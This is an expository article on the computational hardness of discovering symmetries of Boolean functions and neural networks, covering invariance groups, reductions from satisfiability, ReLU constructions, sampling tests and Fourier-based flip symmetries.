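# The computational hardness of discovering symmetries in learning tasks

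## What a symmetry of a task is, and what it means for one to be hard to find

In machine learning, a symmetry of a task is a transformation of the input that leaves the correct output unchanged for every input. For example, shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left does not change which animal it shows, and listing a molecule's atoms in a different order does not change its energy. Engineers who know a symmetry beforehand can build it into a model, which then usually needs less data. In many scientific problems, nobody knows the symmetry beforehand, and researchers have to find it from the data or from a model that has already learned the task. This is called symmetry discovery. Several results in theoretical computer science show that it can be as hard as solving the task itself, while others give fast methods that work under particular conditions.

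These results are consistent with each other because they concern different sets of candidate transformations and searchers with different information, and they often use "hard" in different senses. A function of three bits is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

### A function of three bits

The majority function on three bits outputs 1 if at least two of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its output depends only on how many bits are 1, so reordering the bits never changes it. There are 3! = 6 reorderings, including the one that leaves every bit in place.

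These six form a group, a set of reversible transformations that contains the composition of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The symmetries of a task always form a group. If neither g nor h changes the answer, then applying one after the other doesn't change it either, and neither does undoing g. The group acts on the inputs, which means that each member g sends each input x to an input g·x, the do-nothing transformation leaves x where it is, and applying h and then g has the same effect as applying their composition gh. A member g is a symmetry of the function f when f(g·x) = f(x) for every x. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, a draft textbook chapter, defines a symmetry of a learning problem the same way, as an invertible map on the inputs that preserves the label.

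The word "every" allows no exceptions. A half turn maps a handwritten 8 to an 8 and a 0 to a 0, but it turns a 6 into a 9, so it is not a symmetry of digit recognition, though it is a symmetry of most image tasks. This is the stock example, repeated in *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*.

The invariance group of a function is the set of all its symmetries within some larger group of candidates, called the reference group. It depends on the reference group, which therefore has to be stated. Grech and Kisielewicz (2013), in *Symmetry groups of Boolean Functions*, use all n! reorderings of the n input positions. Within that reference group, majority on three bits has all six reorderings as symmetries. If the candidates also include flipping any chosen set of bits before reordering, there are 48 of them, from 8 flip patterns (one of which flips nothing) and 6 reorderings. The invariance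 group still has six members, because no candidate that flips a bit preserves majority. Flipping one bit of 110 can leave a single 1, and flipping two or three bits of 111 leaves at most one 1.

The index is the size of the reference group divided by the size of the invariance group, here 48/6 = 8. A candidate drawn at random is a symmetry with probability one over the index, here one in eight. The index is also the number of distinct functions the reference group can turn f into, here majority itself and the seven variants that negate some of the bits first. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd, also depends only on the count, but flipping any two bits leaves it unchanged too. It therefore has 24 symmetries among the 48 candidates, and its index is 2.

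A generating set describes a group without listing all of it. It is a set of transformations whose combinations give all the rest. Two are enough for the six reorderings: swapping the first two positions and rotating all three by one place. As Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026) recall in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, every finite group of size N has a generating set of at most log₂ N transformations. A search algorithm could therefore output generators even when the group is too large to list.

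Some symmetries of a function can also force others. Grech and Kisielewicz point out that a three-bit function which does not change under rotation cannot change under any of the six reorderings. Rotation carries 001 to 010 and 100, so the function must take the same value on every input with exactly one 1, and likewise on every input with two 1s. No three-bit function therefore has exactly the three rotations as its invariance group. On four and five positions, rotational symmetry similarly forces mirror symmetry, but from six positions on, some functions have the rotations and no other symmetries.

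### What a symmetry is good for

The orbit of an input is the set of inputs the group can turn it into. Under the six reorderings, the eight three-bit inputs fall into four orbits: 000 by itself, the three inputs with a single one, the three with two ones, and 111 by itself. An invariant function has one value on each orbit, so four values describe it, while an arbitrary function needs eight. Only 2⁴ = 16 of the 2⁸ = 256 functions on three bits are therefore invariant. In general, the number of invariant functions is two to the power of the number of orbits. *9-variable Boolean Functions with Nonlinearity 242 in the Generalized Rotation Class* (2008) uses this rule to narrow a search for cryptographic functions.

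The saving is trivial on three bits, but on 20 bits reordering groups the 1,048,576 inputs into just 21 orbits. A person can see what a function does by reading a table of 21 lines but not one of a million, so someone trying to explain a trained model would like to know its symmetries first.

Learners gain in a similar way. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) studied kernel ridge regression, a standard method of fitting smooth functions to data. They proved that knowing a finite symmetry group effectively multiplies the number of samples by the size of the group, because each labelled point gives information about its whole orbit.

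How much a learner gains from knowing the symmetries also depends on the reference group. The largest possible group contains all 8! = 40,320 rearrangements of the eight inputs. Any rearrangement that moves inputs only among those with the same label is then a symmetry of majority, which gives 4! × 4! = 576 symmetries. A learner who knew all 576 would know which inputs belong together and would need only one label per class. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* makes this observation and adds that nobody is likely to know such a rearrangement is a symmetry without already knowing f. If the reference group contains only the reorderings, knowing the symmetries helps far less. Majority, parity, "exactly two ones" and the other thirteen invariant functions all have the same six symmetries, and the learner still needs four labels.

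A symmetry of a task is easy to confuse with equivariance and with symmetries among a neural network's weights. A function is equivariant when its output transforms in step with its input. For example, if a street scene is shifted, the outline that marks the cars should shift by the same amount. Weight symmetries arise because renumbering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change the function it computes. These symmetries exist whatever the network has learned, so they provide no information about the task.

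### Four problems and three searchers

"Finding the symmetries" can refer to several problems. Checking means determining whether a proposed transformation g satisfies f(g·x) = f(x) for every x. The existence problem asks whether the reference group contains any symmetry other than the identity. A more ambitious goal is to find a generating set for the whole invariance group. Learning the function means producing a rule that predicts f on new inputs, whether or not the rule mentions symmetry.

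A generating set immediately shows whether a symmetry exists, and a searcher can use it to list the symmetries one by one. A "yes" to the existence question may not come with an example. Being able to check whether a given candidate is a symmetry helps with the other problems only when the list of candidates is short or symmetries are common among them. Soleymani and colleagues treat testing a given symmetry as a separate problem with its own literature, and define discovery as recovering a generating set for an unknown subgroup (a group inside a group) of a known reference group.

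How hard a symmetry is to find depends as much on the searcher's access to the task as on the task itself. With example access, she receives random inputs together with their correct outputs. With query access, she chooses an input and receives its output. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) defines both formally, as an "example oracle" and a "membership query oracle". With a full description, she has the circuit, the formula or the network's weights. Examples are the easiest kind of access to get, and often the only kind. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) mentions weather and financial markets, where nobody can choose the conditions and observe the outcome.

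Each kind of access includes the weaker ones. Someone with query access can query a uniformly random input to get a random example, and someone with the circuit can run it to answer any query. So a fast method that works from uniformly random examples also works with queries or the circuit. A problem that is hard even with the circuit is therefore hard with weaker access too, but a proof that random examples are not enough doesn't show that the problem is hard for someone who has the circuit.

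Checking whether g is a symmetry can take far more data with random examples than with queries. To test g by direct comparison, a searcher needs the labels of both x and g·x. With queries she can ask for both, and if g fails on one input in a hundred, about 300 random pairs will expose it 95% of the time. With random examples she has to wait until both members of a pair turn up, which takes roughly a thousand examples for 20-bit inputs and roughly 10¹⁵ for 100-bit inputs. She can avoid the wait only by assuming something about f. Soleymani and colleagues do this by fitting a regression with and without the constraint that g is a symmetry, and comparing the errors on fresh data.

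A g that fails on one input in a hundred is an approximate symmetry, which is good enough for many purposes. But the transformations that nearly preserve f need not form a group. If g and h each fail on 1% of uniformly random inputs, their composition may fail on 2%, and longer compositions may fail on most inputs. *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* makes the same point about slight distortions of an image, which add up to large ones. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025), however, finds that in its model, imposing a known group on a learner exactly can take a number of steps proportional to the size of the group, while imposing it approximately can take only a number proportional to the logarithm of that size. This result is about enforcing a known symmetry, so it does not imply that approximate symmetries are easy to find.

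### Why going through the candidates fails

The obvious way to find a symmetry is to try every candidate. On n bits there are 2ⁿ flip patterns and n! reorderings. For n = 20, a computer can easily run through the roughly one million flip patterns, but the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ reorderings would take about 77 years at a billion per second. Confirming a single candidate may also require going through a million inputs. At n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ flip patterns alone.

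Listing the possible invariance groups takes even longer than listing individual transformations. The 20-bit flip patterns form a group with only about a million members, but it has more than 10³⁰ subgroups. By the logarithm rule, 61 reorderings are always enough to generate the invariance group of a 20-bit function, even when that group has quintillions of members, so the length of the answer is not the obstacle.

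But a long list of candidates does not prove that a problem is hard. Sorting twenty names also means picking one order out of 20!, yet a computer can do it in fewer than a hundred comparisons because each one rules out a large share of the remaining orders. Arguing that symmetry discovery has no such shortcut requires a different kind of evidence.

### Reductions and complexity classes

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of the problem's description, such as n² or n³, as opposed to 2ⁿ. They can rarely prove that no efficient method exists, but they can link problems through reductions. A reduction translates problem A into problem B so that an efficient method for B would give one for A. If nobody has found an efficient method for A in fifty years of trying, nobody is likely to find one for B either.

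The usual choice for A is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula φ over n true-or-false variables is true under any assignment. A short reduction to symmetry checking adds one extra bit b, defines f(x, b) = φ(x) AND b, and proposes the transformation that flips b and leaves x alone. When b is 0 the output is 0, and when b is 1 the output is φ(x), so flipping b preserves the output for every input exactly when φ is false for every x. Anyone with an efficient way to check symmetries of formulas could therefore decide satisfiability. The reduction runs from the problem already believed hard to the new one, a direction beginners often get backwards.

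This example also shows why it can be hard to decide whether a symmetry is exact. If exactly one assignment satisfies φ, flipping b fails on only two of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ inputs. It is a symmetry for any practical purpose, and a test using a few hundred random queries would accept it as one, but an exact test has to detect those two inputs.

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. For satisfiability, that proof is a satisfying assignment. In coNP, every "no" answer has such a proof. Checking whether g is a symmetry of f belongs to coNP because a single input x with f(g·x) ≠ f(x) proves that it isn't, while there may be no short proof that g works on every input. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and coNP-hard if every problem in coNP does. Nearly everyone in the field expects that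 NP-hard problems have no efficient methods, but nobody has proved it.

The existence question is whether there is a nontrivial g such that, for all x, f(g·x) = f(x). Questions of the form "there is a choice such that for all inputs" make up the next level, Sigma-2. Knowing the right g does not settle the question quickly, because checking it is a coNP question. This assumes that g has a short description, as reorderings and flip patterns do but an arbitrary shuffle of 2ⁿ inputs does not. The form of the question gives only an upper bound on its difficulty, so a problem stated in Sigma-2 form can be much easier than that form suggests.

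NP-hardness is also a worst-case claim: assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient method solves every instance, but almost all instances may still be easy. For example, suppose a coin toss sets f's output for each input. Even the smallest reordering, a swap of two positions, then changes the output on about a quarter of the inputs, so comparing f on ten random inputs with f on their swapped versions will usually show that the swap is not a symmetry. Average-case hardness is the stronger claim that instances drawn from a stated distribution are typically hard. Cryptography depends on it because a code that is hard to break for only a few keys is useless.

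### The claim, and what it leaves unsaid

Ensign, Neville and colleagues (2017) write in *The Complexity of Explaining Neural Networks Through (group) Invariants* that "if we can find the symmetries of a problem then we can solve it". They use this idea to show that various questions about the invariants of neural networks are NP-hard, "even in approximate settings".

The claim runs from symmetries to solutions, and the converse does not follow. With a full description the converse looks false, because someone who has φ(x) AND b can compute the output for any input but may still have no efficient way to tell whether flipping b matters. The claim also does not mean that a known symmetry makes learning easy. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) proves lower bounds, for a broad family of learning algorithms, on the work needed to learn functions that invariant networks generate.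 In many of those bounds, the symmetry reduces the work only by a factor proportional to the size of the group, which helps little when the original amount of work is exponential and the group is modest.

A claim that one problem is "as hard as" another must therefore specify which is at least as hard as the other, and what access the searcher has to the function. NP-hardness concerns problems whose input can be written down in full, so the searcher in Ensign and colleagues' result has the whole function, the strongest of the three kinds of access. A searcher with only random examples can do no better in general, and she may also fail because the examples don't contain enough information to identify the symmetry, however long she computes.

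## Why finding a symmetry of a circuit or network can solve a hard problem

Someone who has a complete formula or network can compute its output for any input but may still be unable to tell whether a given transformation is a symmetry. We can see why from the reduction from satisfiability, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### A three-variable formula

The formula φ(x) = (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR NOT x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃) is true only when all four bracketed clauses are true. The first two clauses can both be true only if x₁ is 1, because either x₂ or NOT x₂ is false. Then (NOT x₁ OR x₃) requires x₃ to be 1, and (NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃) requires x₂ to be 0. The only satisfying assignment is 101.

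Adding a bit b gives the function f(x, b) = φ(x) AND b. Of the sixteen inputs to f, only 1011 gives the output 1. Flipping b changes 1011 to 1010 and the output from 1 to 0, so the flip is not a symmetry. Any input whose output changes under this flip must start with 101, so finding one solves φ.

Adding the clause (NOT x₁ OR x₂), which is false at 101, leaves φ with no satisfying assignment. Then f is 0 on all sixteen inputs, so flipping b is a symmetry.

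A checker that outputs only yes or no would be enough to recover the solution. For the original f, it outputs "no" because flipping b is not a symmetry, so φ has a solution. Fixing x₁ at 0 makes the flip a symmetry, so x₁ must be 1 in any solution. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the flip is not a symmetry, so a solution with those values exists. Fixing x₃ at 0 as well makes the flip a symmetry again, so x₃ must be 1. These four checks give the solution 101, and a formula with 100 variables would take at most 101 checks.

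Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, uses this construction to prove that it is coNP-complete to decide whether flipping a given input bit of a circuit leaves the output unchanged on every input. This means the problem is coNP-hard and, like symmetry checking in general, belongs to coNP. The opposite question, whether the flip ever changes the output, is NP-complete, and answering either question answers the other.

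Xu treats the theorem as a known baseline because its problem is a special case of circuit equivalence, which asks whether two circuits compute the same function. Here the two circuits are the original with b fixed at 0 and the original with b fixed at 1. Beyersdorff, Meier, Thomas and Vollmer had already shown that equivalence is coNP-complete for some sets of allowed logical operations and very easy for the rest. In a formula built only from exclusive-or, for example, flipping a bit is a symmetry exactly when the bit appears an even number of times, so counting its appearances is enough. Deciding whether flipping b is a symmetry stays hard even when every other input bit is known to matter, so the difficulty does not come from having many useless bits.

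### From formulas to networks

A threshold unit outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold, and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1, a threshold of 1 gives OR, and a threshold equal to the number of inputs gives AND. A single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT. Any formula therefore translates into a network of threshold units, with about one unit per logical operation.

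Most modern networks use smoother units. A common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) builds the logical operations from these units. NOT x is 1 − x, and the OR of three bits is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 0 when all three bits are 0 and 1 otherwise. The paper handles AND by adding up the n bits, since the sum equals n only when all of them are 1.

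The same ingredients give a compact network for φ(x) AND b. Assign one unit to each clause, and have it output 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true:

- (x₁ OR x₂): v₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- (x₁ OR NOT x₂): v₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- (NOT x₁ OR x₃): v₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₃)
- (NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃): v₄ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1)

The output is ReLU(b − v₁ − v₂ − v₃ − v₄). At the assignment 101, all four units give 0, so the output is b. At any other assignment, at least one unit gives 1, so the output is 0.

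This works for inputs of 0 and 1, but a real network also accepts values in between. If every xᵢ is ½, all four clause units give 0 and the output is b. The unit for the fifth clause, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), also gives 0, so flipping b (replacing it by 1 − b) changes the output even though the five-clause formula has no solution. The construction therefore needs a term that penalises fractional inputs. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* uses a small gadget built from two ReLU units for the same purpose.

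One repair is to subtract, for each variable, its distance d(xᵢ) from the nearer of 0 and 1. On inputs between 0 and 1, d(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − ½). Suppose rounding each xᵢ to the nearest bit makes some clause false. The unit for that clause outputs 1 at the rounded assignment, and moving back to x lowers its output by at most the sum of the distances. The clause units and the distances therefore add up to at least 1, and the network outputs 0. So if φ has no solution, the network outputs 0 on every input between 0 and 1, and flipping b is an exact symmetry. If the symmetry fails at any input, rounding that input gives a satisfying assignment.

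For a formula with m clauses and n variables, the repaired network needs one hidden layer of m + 2n + 1 units. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 601 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves a similar hardness result for networks with just one hidden layer and one output. It also uses a reduction from satisfiability, in this case to the problem of deciding whether any permitted input leads to an output in a specified range.

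*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that deciding whether an input feature is redundant everywhere is coNP-complete even for a perceptron, which is a single threshold unit. The proof is a reduction from subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a given target. For example, a perceptron might have three input bits with weights 3, 5 and 6, a fourth bit b with weight 1, and a threshold of 11. Flipping b changes the output only if the other bits contribute exactly 10. No subset of 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 10, so flipping b is a symmetry. If the threshold were 12, flipping b would change the output when the other bits contributed 5 + 6 = 11, so it would not be a symmetry.

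But this second kind of hardness depends on very large weights. If a unit has 100 inputs with whole-number weights between 0 and 1,000, the possible totals run from 0 to 100,000, and a computer can work out which of them occur by adding one input at a time. The problem becomes hard when the number of digits in the weights grows with the number of inputs. The clause network's hardness doesn't depend on large weights, since all its weights are small.

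### The argument of Ensign and colleagues

The idea that a network is best understood through the variation it discards is much older than these constructions. Ensign and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who studied perceptrons in the 1960s. On this view, a network succeeds by finding representations that discard input variation that doesn't affect the task, such as the position of a face in a photograph. Group operations are a natural way to describe this variation, so knowing the groups would explain much of why the network works. Finding the groups also has a practical motive, since other researchers had found that giving a network explicit information about its invariances can improve training.

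Two of the four, Paul and Venkatasubramanian, had already tried to build such an explanation in *Why Does Unsupervised Deep Learning Work?* (2014). They studied pretraining, which trains a network one layer at a time before the main training begins. They argued that pretraining amounts to a search for features with the smallest orbits, which are in a sense the simplest, and that this would explain why deep networks learn simple features first. Since the networks themselves may not form groups, the argument uses "shadow" groups whose members closely approximate the networks.

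The 2017 paper examines how hard it is to discover such invariances, and its NP-hardness results are discouraging. The AND construction illustrates the idea behind those results but is not their proof. Ensign and colleagues published a journal version of the paper in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020.

Their results hold for any universal architecture, meaning roughly one that can represent any function. The AND construction suggests that the difficulty comes from the function f, so any architecture that can represent f inherits it. However, a reduction has to produce its network quickly, so the network can't be exponentially larger than the formula, and universality alone doesn't guarantee a network that small. The ReLU network above is small enough, but it is constructed by hand, and the argument gives no reason to expect training to produce one like it.

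Symmetries also determine a solution in another sense. *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* (2016) proves that the full group of invariances of a yes/no function determines the function, up to which class gets which label. These invariances are drawn from all rearrangements of the inputs, as were the 576 symmetries of majority, which show which inputs share a label. The theorem needs the full invariance group, which is enormous and contains as much information as a table of the function. In the AND construction, by contrast, knowing whether one flip is a symmetry is enough to settle whether φ has a solution.

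### One exception in 2⁵⁰

These results may matter little to someone who would accept an approximate answer. Suppose φ has 50 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. Flipping b then changes the output of f on only 2 of the 2⁵¹ inputs, or about one in 10¹⁵. The constant function 0 agrees with f on every input but one, and every transformation of the inputs is a symmetry of a constant function. "It outputs 0" is therefore an excellent description of how f behaves on typical inputs, and it takes no effort to find.

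The AND construction isn't hard for a searcher who can tolerate errors on 1% of inputs, however many solutions φ has. If at least 1% of assignments satisfy φ, a few hundred random guesses will very probably include one, so a solution is easy to find. If fewer than 1% do, flipping b preserves the output on more than 99% of inputs.

The exact problem, however, stays hard even when formulas have at most one solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed this with a method that Xu also relies on. Given a formula with k variables, pick a random number between 0 and k and add that many random parity constraints, each requiring the number of ones in a random subset of the variables to be even, or to be odd. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. If the original formula had any solutions, exactly one remains with probability at least 1/(8(k + 1)), which is 1 in 408 for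 k = 50, and the process can be repeated as often as needed. An efficient method that worked only on formulas with at most one solution would therefore give an efficient randomised method for all formulas. When a formula has at most one solution, flipping b is either an exact symmetry or fails on just two inputs.

Whether two inputs matter depends on the purpose. A program that checks a 50-bit password also differs from the constant 0 on only one input, and that input is the only interesting thing about it. Such rare exceptions matter to someone auditing a system for a hidden trigger, but usually not to someone who wants to know what a model does with ordinary photographs.

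A symmetry can be easy to impose exactly even when it is hard to detect. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* measures how far a function is from symmetric by the average squared difference between f(x) and f(g·x). For a function with outputs 0 and 1, this is the share of inputs where applying g changes the output. The paper imposes symmetry by averaging a function over transformed inputs. For f(x, b), this means averaging f(x, 0) and f(x, 1), which gives φ(x)/2 and so removes the dependence on b. This imposes the symmetry exactly with two evaluations per input, although deciding whether f already had it is coNP-complete.

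### Checking a proposed symmetry by sampling

To test whether a proposed transformation g fails on at least 1% of inputs, a searcher can compare f(x) with f(g·x) on random inputs x. If g fails on exactly 1% of inputs, it passes m independent comparisons with probability 0.99ᵐ, which drops below 5% at m = 299. This is why the earlier figure for 95% confidence was about 300 checks. If g fails more often, the same number of checks is more likely to detect it.

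The number of checks depends on the tolerance and the confidence required, but not on the number of input bits, the size of the network, or the complexity of g. Detecting a failure on one input in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks, and detecting one on one input in a million takes about 3 million. For a failure share of 2⁻⁵⁰, it takes 3.4 × 10¹⁵ checks, three times the number of assignments to try. Raising the confidence adds far fewer checks. For a failure on 1% of inputs, cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to one in a million raises the number of checks from 299 to only 1,375.

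When a rule has few enough inputs, one can check every assignment instead of sampling. For a rule with 20 binary inputs from a self-driving benchmark, Xu checked all 2²⁰ assignments and confirmed that a recorded "road clear" value follows from four of the other inputs.

If g passes 299 checks, then unless the searcher was unlucky, it fails on less than 1% of inputs from the distribution she sampled. This does not prove that g is a symmetry, or even that it probably is. If she tests an image classifier on random pixels, it may give the same answer almost every time, and then nearly any transformation will pass. The same transformation could fail on half of all real photographs, so she should draw x from the inputs she cares about.

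Testing a whole group can take as few checks as testing a single transformation. Checking a few generators is risky because small errors add up when transformations are composed many times, as explained in the introduction to symmetry. It is safer to draw both the input and the member of the group at random for each check. If a random member fails on 1% of uniformly random inputs on average, then no member fails on more than 2%. This is because, for any member g and a random member h, whenever f(g·x) and f(x) differ, at least one of them differs from f(h·x), and each of those events has probability 1%. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* proves a mean-square counterpart, with a factor of 4 in place of 2. So 299 random checks can support the claim that all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ reorderings of 20 bits nearly preserve a function.

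Sampling also limits what a hardness result about approximate symmetry can mean. If it were NP-hard to distinguish an exact symmetry from a transformation that fails on 1% of uniformly random inputs, these 299 checks would give an efficient randomised method for every problem in NP. Hardly anyone believes such a method exists. So if NP-hardness has its usual meaning, Ensign and colleagues' claim of hardness in approximate settings must concern a different question or a different notion of error.

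Approximately counting the exact symmetries is one problem of this kind that remains hard. Suppose we replace b with 50 extra bits, let f be 1 when φ(x) is true and all 50 bits are 1, and take the flip patterns as the reference group. If φ has n variables and no solution, f is always 0 and all 2ⁿ⁺⁵⁰ patterns are symmetries. If φ has a solution, no pattern that flips any of the extra bits can be a symmetry, so at most 2ⁿ patterns remain. An estimate of the number of symmetries would therefore be enough to decide whether φ has a solution, even if it was wrong by a factor of a million. Finding approximate symmetries is trivial, however, because f outputs 1 on at most a 2⁻⁵⁰ share of inputs, which makes every flip pattern an excellent approximate symmetry in both cases.

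### Finding the candidate

All of these checks start with a transformation or group that somebody has already proposed. In the AND construction, the problem specifies the flip of b. A researcher studying an unfamiliar function usually has only a reference group and must find a candidate symmetry herself.

She is limited by computation, not by the number of test inputs. There are 100! ways to reorder 100 input positions, or about 10¹⁵⁸ candidates. By the same arithmetic, about 36,500 random inputs are enough to catch, with 95% confidence, every reordering that fails on 1% of inputs or more. So few are enough because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But she would still have to compare f(x) with f(g·x) separately for each candidate g, and no computer could do that for 10¹⁵⁸ candidates.

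Approximate symmetry discovery therefore resembles satisfiability in that a good candidate can be checked quickly, but being able to check candidates doesn't provide a way to find one. Some functions have structure that helps guide the search for the right transformation, while others have little. Even deciding whether any nontrivial symmetry exists can be hard.

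## How hard it is to decide whether any symmetry exists

Deciding whether a function has any nontrivial symmetry seems harder than checking a proposed one, because the searcher has no candidate to start from. But she can also answer "yes" after finding any such symmetry, even one unrelated to what she wanted to know. This complicates proofs that the problem is hard. Bit flips are the simplest reference group in which to see why.

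### Flip patterns that preserve a set of solutions

We can write a flip pattern as a string v of n bits, with a 1 in each position it flips. Applying the pattern to an input x gives x ⊕ v, the bit-by-bit sum of x and v with 1 + 1 = 0. A function's solutions are the inputs where it outputs 1, and v is a symmetry exactly when adding v to every solution gives back the same set of solutions.

Suppose a function of three bits outputs 1 exactly when x₁ differs from x₂. Its solutions are 100, 101, 010 and 011. The pattern 001 flips only x₃, which doesn't affect the output. The pattern 110 flips both x₁ and x₂, which preserves whether they differ. These two patterns, their combination 111, and 000, which flips nothing, are the function's four symmetries. The other four patterns flip exactly one of x₁ and x₂, which turns every solution into a non-solution.

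The function "x₁ or x₂" has three solutions, 01, 10 and 11, and its only flip symmetry is the trivial one. Flipping the bits in a nonzero pattern changes every input, and flipping them again restores it, so a nontrivial flip symmetry would sort the solutions into pairs. This is impossible for any function with an odd number of solutions. If we allow reorderings, however, "x₁ or x₂" has a nontrivial symmetry, the swap of its two positions.

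If u and v are both flip symmetries, so is u ⊕ v. The flip symmetries therefore form a vector space whose scalars are 0 and 1. This means that the number of flip symmetries is always a power of two, and that at most n of them generate the whole set. In the first example, 001 and 110 generate all four.

A search through small patterns may miss a nontrivial symmetry. The function that outputs 1 when x₃ differs from both x₁ and x₂ has two solutions, 001 and 110, and its only nontrivial flip symmetry is 111. More generally, Xu shows that for any odd number of bits and any nonzero pattern, some small formula has that pattern as its only nontrivial flip symmetry. Trying all single flips and then all pairs therefore doesn't settle whether a nontrivial symmetry exists.

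### Reading the symmetries off a Fourier expansion

A Fourier expansion usually represents a signal as a sum of waves. For functions of bits, the sum uses parity functions instead. Let F(x) be +1 when f(x) is 0 and −1 when f(x) is 1. For each set T of positions, let χ_T(x) be +1 if x has an even number of ones in T and −1 if it has an odd number. Every F is a weighted sum of these 2ⁿ parity functions in exactly one way, and the weight on χ_T is the average of F(x)·χ_T(x) over all inputs. The function's Fourier support is the collection of sets T with nonzero weights.

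Adding v to the input changes the sign of χ_T if v flips an odd number of positions in T, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. So the expansion of F(x ⊕ v) is that of F(x) with the sign of the weight reversed on every such set T. Since each function has only one expansion, v is a symmetry exactly when it flips an even number of positions in every set in the Fourier support. Two bit strings are orthogonal when they have an even number of ones in common, so the flip symmetries are the patterns orthogonal to every set in the support.

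For "x₁ differs from x₂, x₃ free", F is simply the parity function of the set {1, 2}. A symmetry must flip both of these positions or neither, and may do anything to x₃, which gives the same four patterns as before. For "x₁ or x₂", the expansion is

F = −½ + ½·χ₁ + ½·χ₂ + ½·χ₁₂.

At 00 all three parities are +1 and the sum is 1, while at the other three inputs the sum is −1. The support contains {1} and {2}, so a symmetry can't flip x₁ or x₂, which leaves only the trivial pattern.

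Cryptographers have studied these symmetries for decades under the name "linear structures", because a cipher component with many of them is weak. As Xu points out, cryptographers usually work with a function's full table of outputs, which makes the symmetries easy to find. For a 20-bit function, the fast version of the Fourier transform computes all the weights in about 21 million additions, and solving a system of linear equations modulo 2 then gives the symmetries.

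If a circuit on 50 bits has a single solution, every Fourier weight except the one on the empty set is 2⁻⁴⁹ in size, and the function has no nontrivial flip symmetry. If it has no solutions, those weights are all zero, and every flip pattern is a symmetry. The Fourier description is correct in both cases, but using it to decide whether a symmetry exists requires distinguishing 2⁻⁴⁹ from zero.

### Accidental symmetries

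The AND construction, f(x, b) = φ(x) AND b, shows that checking whether the flip of b is a symmetry is as hard as deciding whether φ has no solution. It doesn't prove that the existence problem is hard, because f can have a nontrivial symmetry whether or not φ has a solution. If φ has no solution, f is always 0 and every flip pattern is a symmetry. If φ has a solution, no pattern that flips b is a symmetry, but any flip symmetry of φ is still a symmetry of f. For example, if φ requires only that x₁ differ from x₂ and leaves x₃ free, then φ has four solutions and f has three nontrivial symmetries.

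Accidental symmetries would not matter if the question were only whether some symmetry flips b, since such a symmetry exists exactly when φ has no solution. But the general question is whether any symmetry exists at all, and Xu found that accidental symmetries are common in small satisfiable formulas. Xu describes three natural ways to try to remove them by adding the same extra circuitry to every formula. All three fail because a fixed addition cannot be tailored to the particular symmetries of φ. For example, attaching an extra labelled bit that never interacts with x leaves every symmetry of φ in place.

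Random parity constraints, which Valiant and Vazirani used to cut a formula's solutions down to one, get around this. A set with a single solution has no nontrivial flip symmetry, because any nonzero flip pattern changes that solution. For example, "x₁ differs from x₂, x₃ free" has four solutions. Requiring x₁ + x₃ to be even leaves 101 and 010, with one nontrivial symmetry, 111. Also requiring x₂ to be 1 leaves only 010, which has no nontrivial symmetry.

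The full reduction adds these random constraints to φ and joins b to the result with an AND. If φ has no solution, adding constraints cannot create one, so the answer to the existence question is always "yes". If φ has a solution, the constraints sometimes leave exactly one, and then the answer is "no".

A single "no" therefore proves that φ has a solution, but a single "yes" proves little. In the worst case, an attempt on a satisfiable formula with 50 variables has a 1 in 408 chance of giving a "no". At that rate, 1,221 independent attempts give at least one "no" with 95% probability, and 5,630 reduce the chance of missing it to one in a million. In Xu's simulations on small formulas, 57% to 73% of satisfiable instances got a misleading "yes" on a single attempt, and at most 12% got one on all of 16 attempts.

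An efficient method for the existence problem would thus give an efficient randomised method for satisfiability. This is what Xu means by calling the existence problem coNP-hard under randomised reductions. The result comes from a single-author preprint from August 2026, but this part of the argument is short enough to check in full.

The problem stays hard even when the searcher knows that solutions exist. This answers a possible objection that the hard "yes" cases here are all functions with no solutions, which nobody would want to analyse. Xu adds two solutions that are always present and differ only in one extra bit. If φ has no solution, those two are the only solutions and flipping the extra bit swaps them, so a nontrivial symmetry exists. If the constraints leave φ with exactly one solution, there are three in total, and a function with an odd number of solutions has no nontrivial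 flip symmetry.

### Circuits without NOT

Randomness is unnecessary for monotone functions, where changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Circuits built only from AND and OR compute such functions. Xu shows that every flip symmetry of a monotone function flips only bits the function ignores, and notes that this result appears to be new even though linear structures have long been studied.

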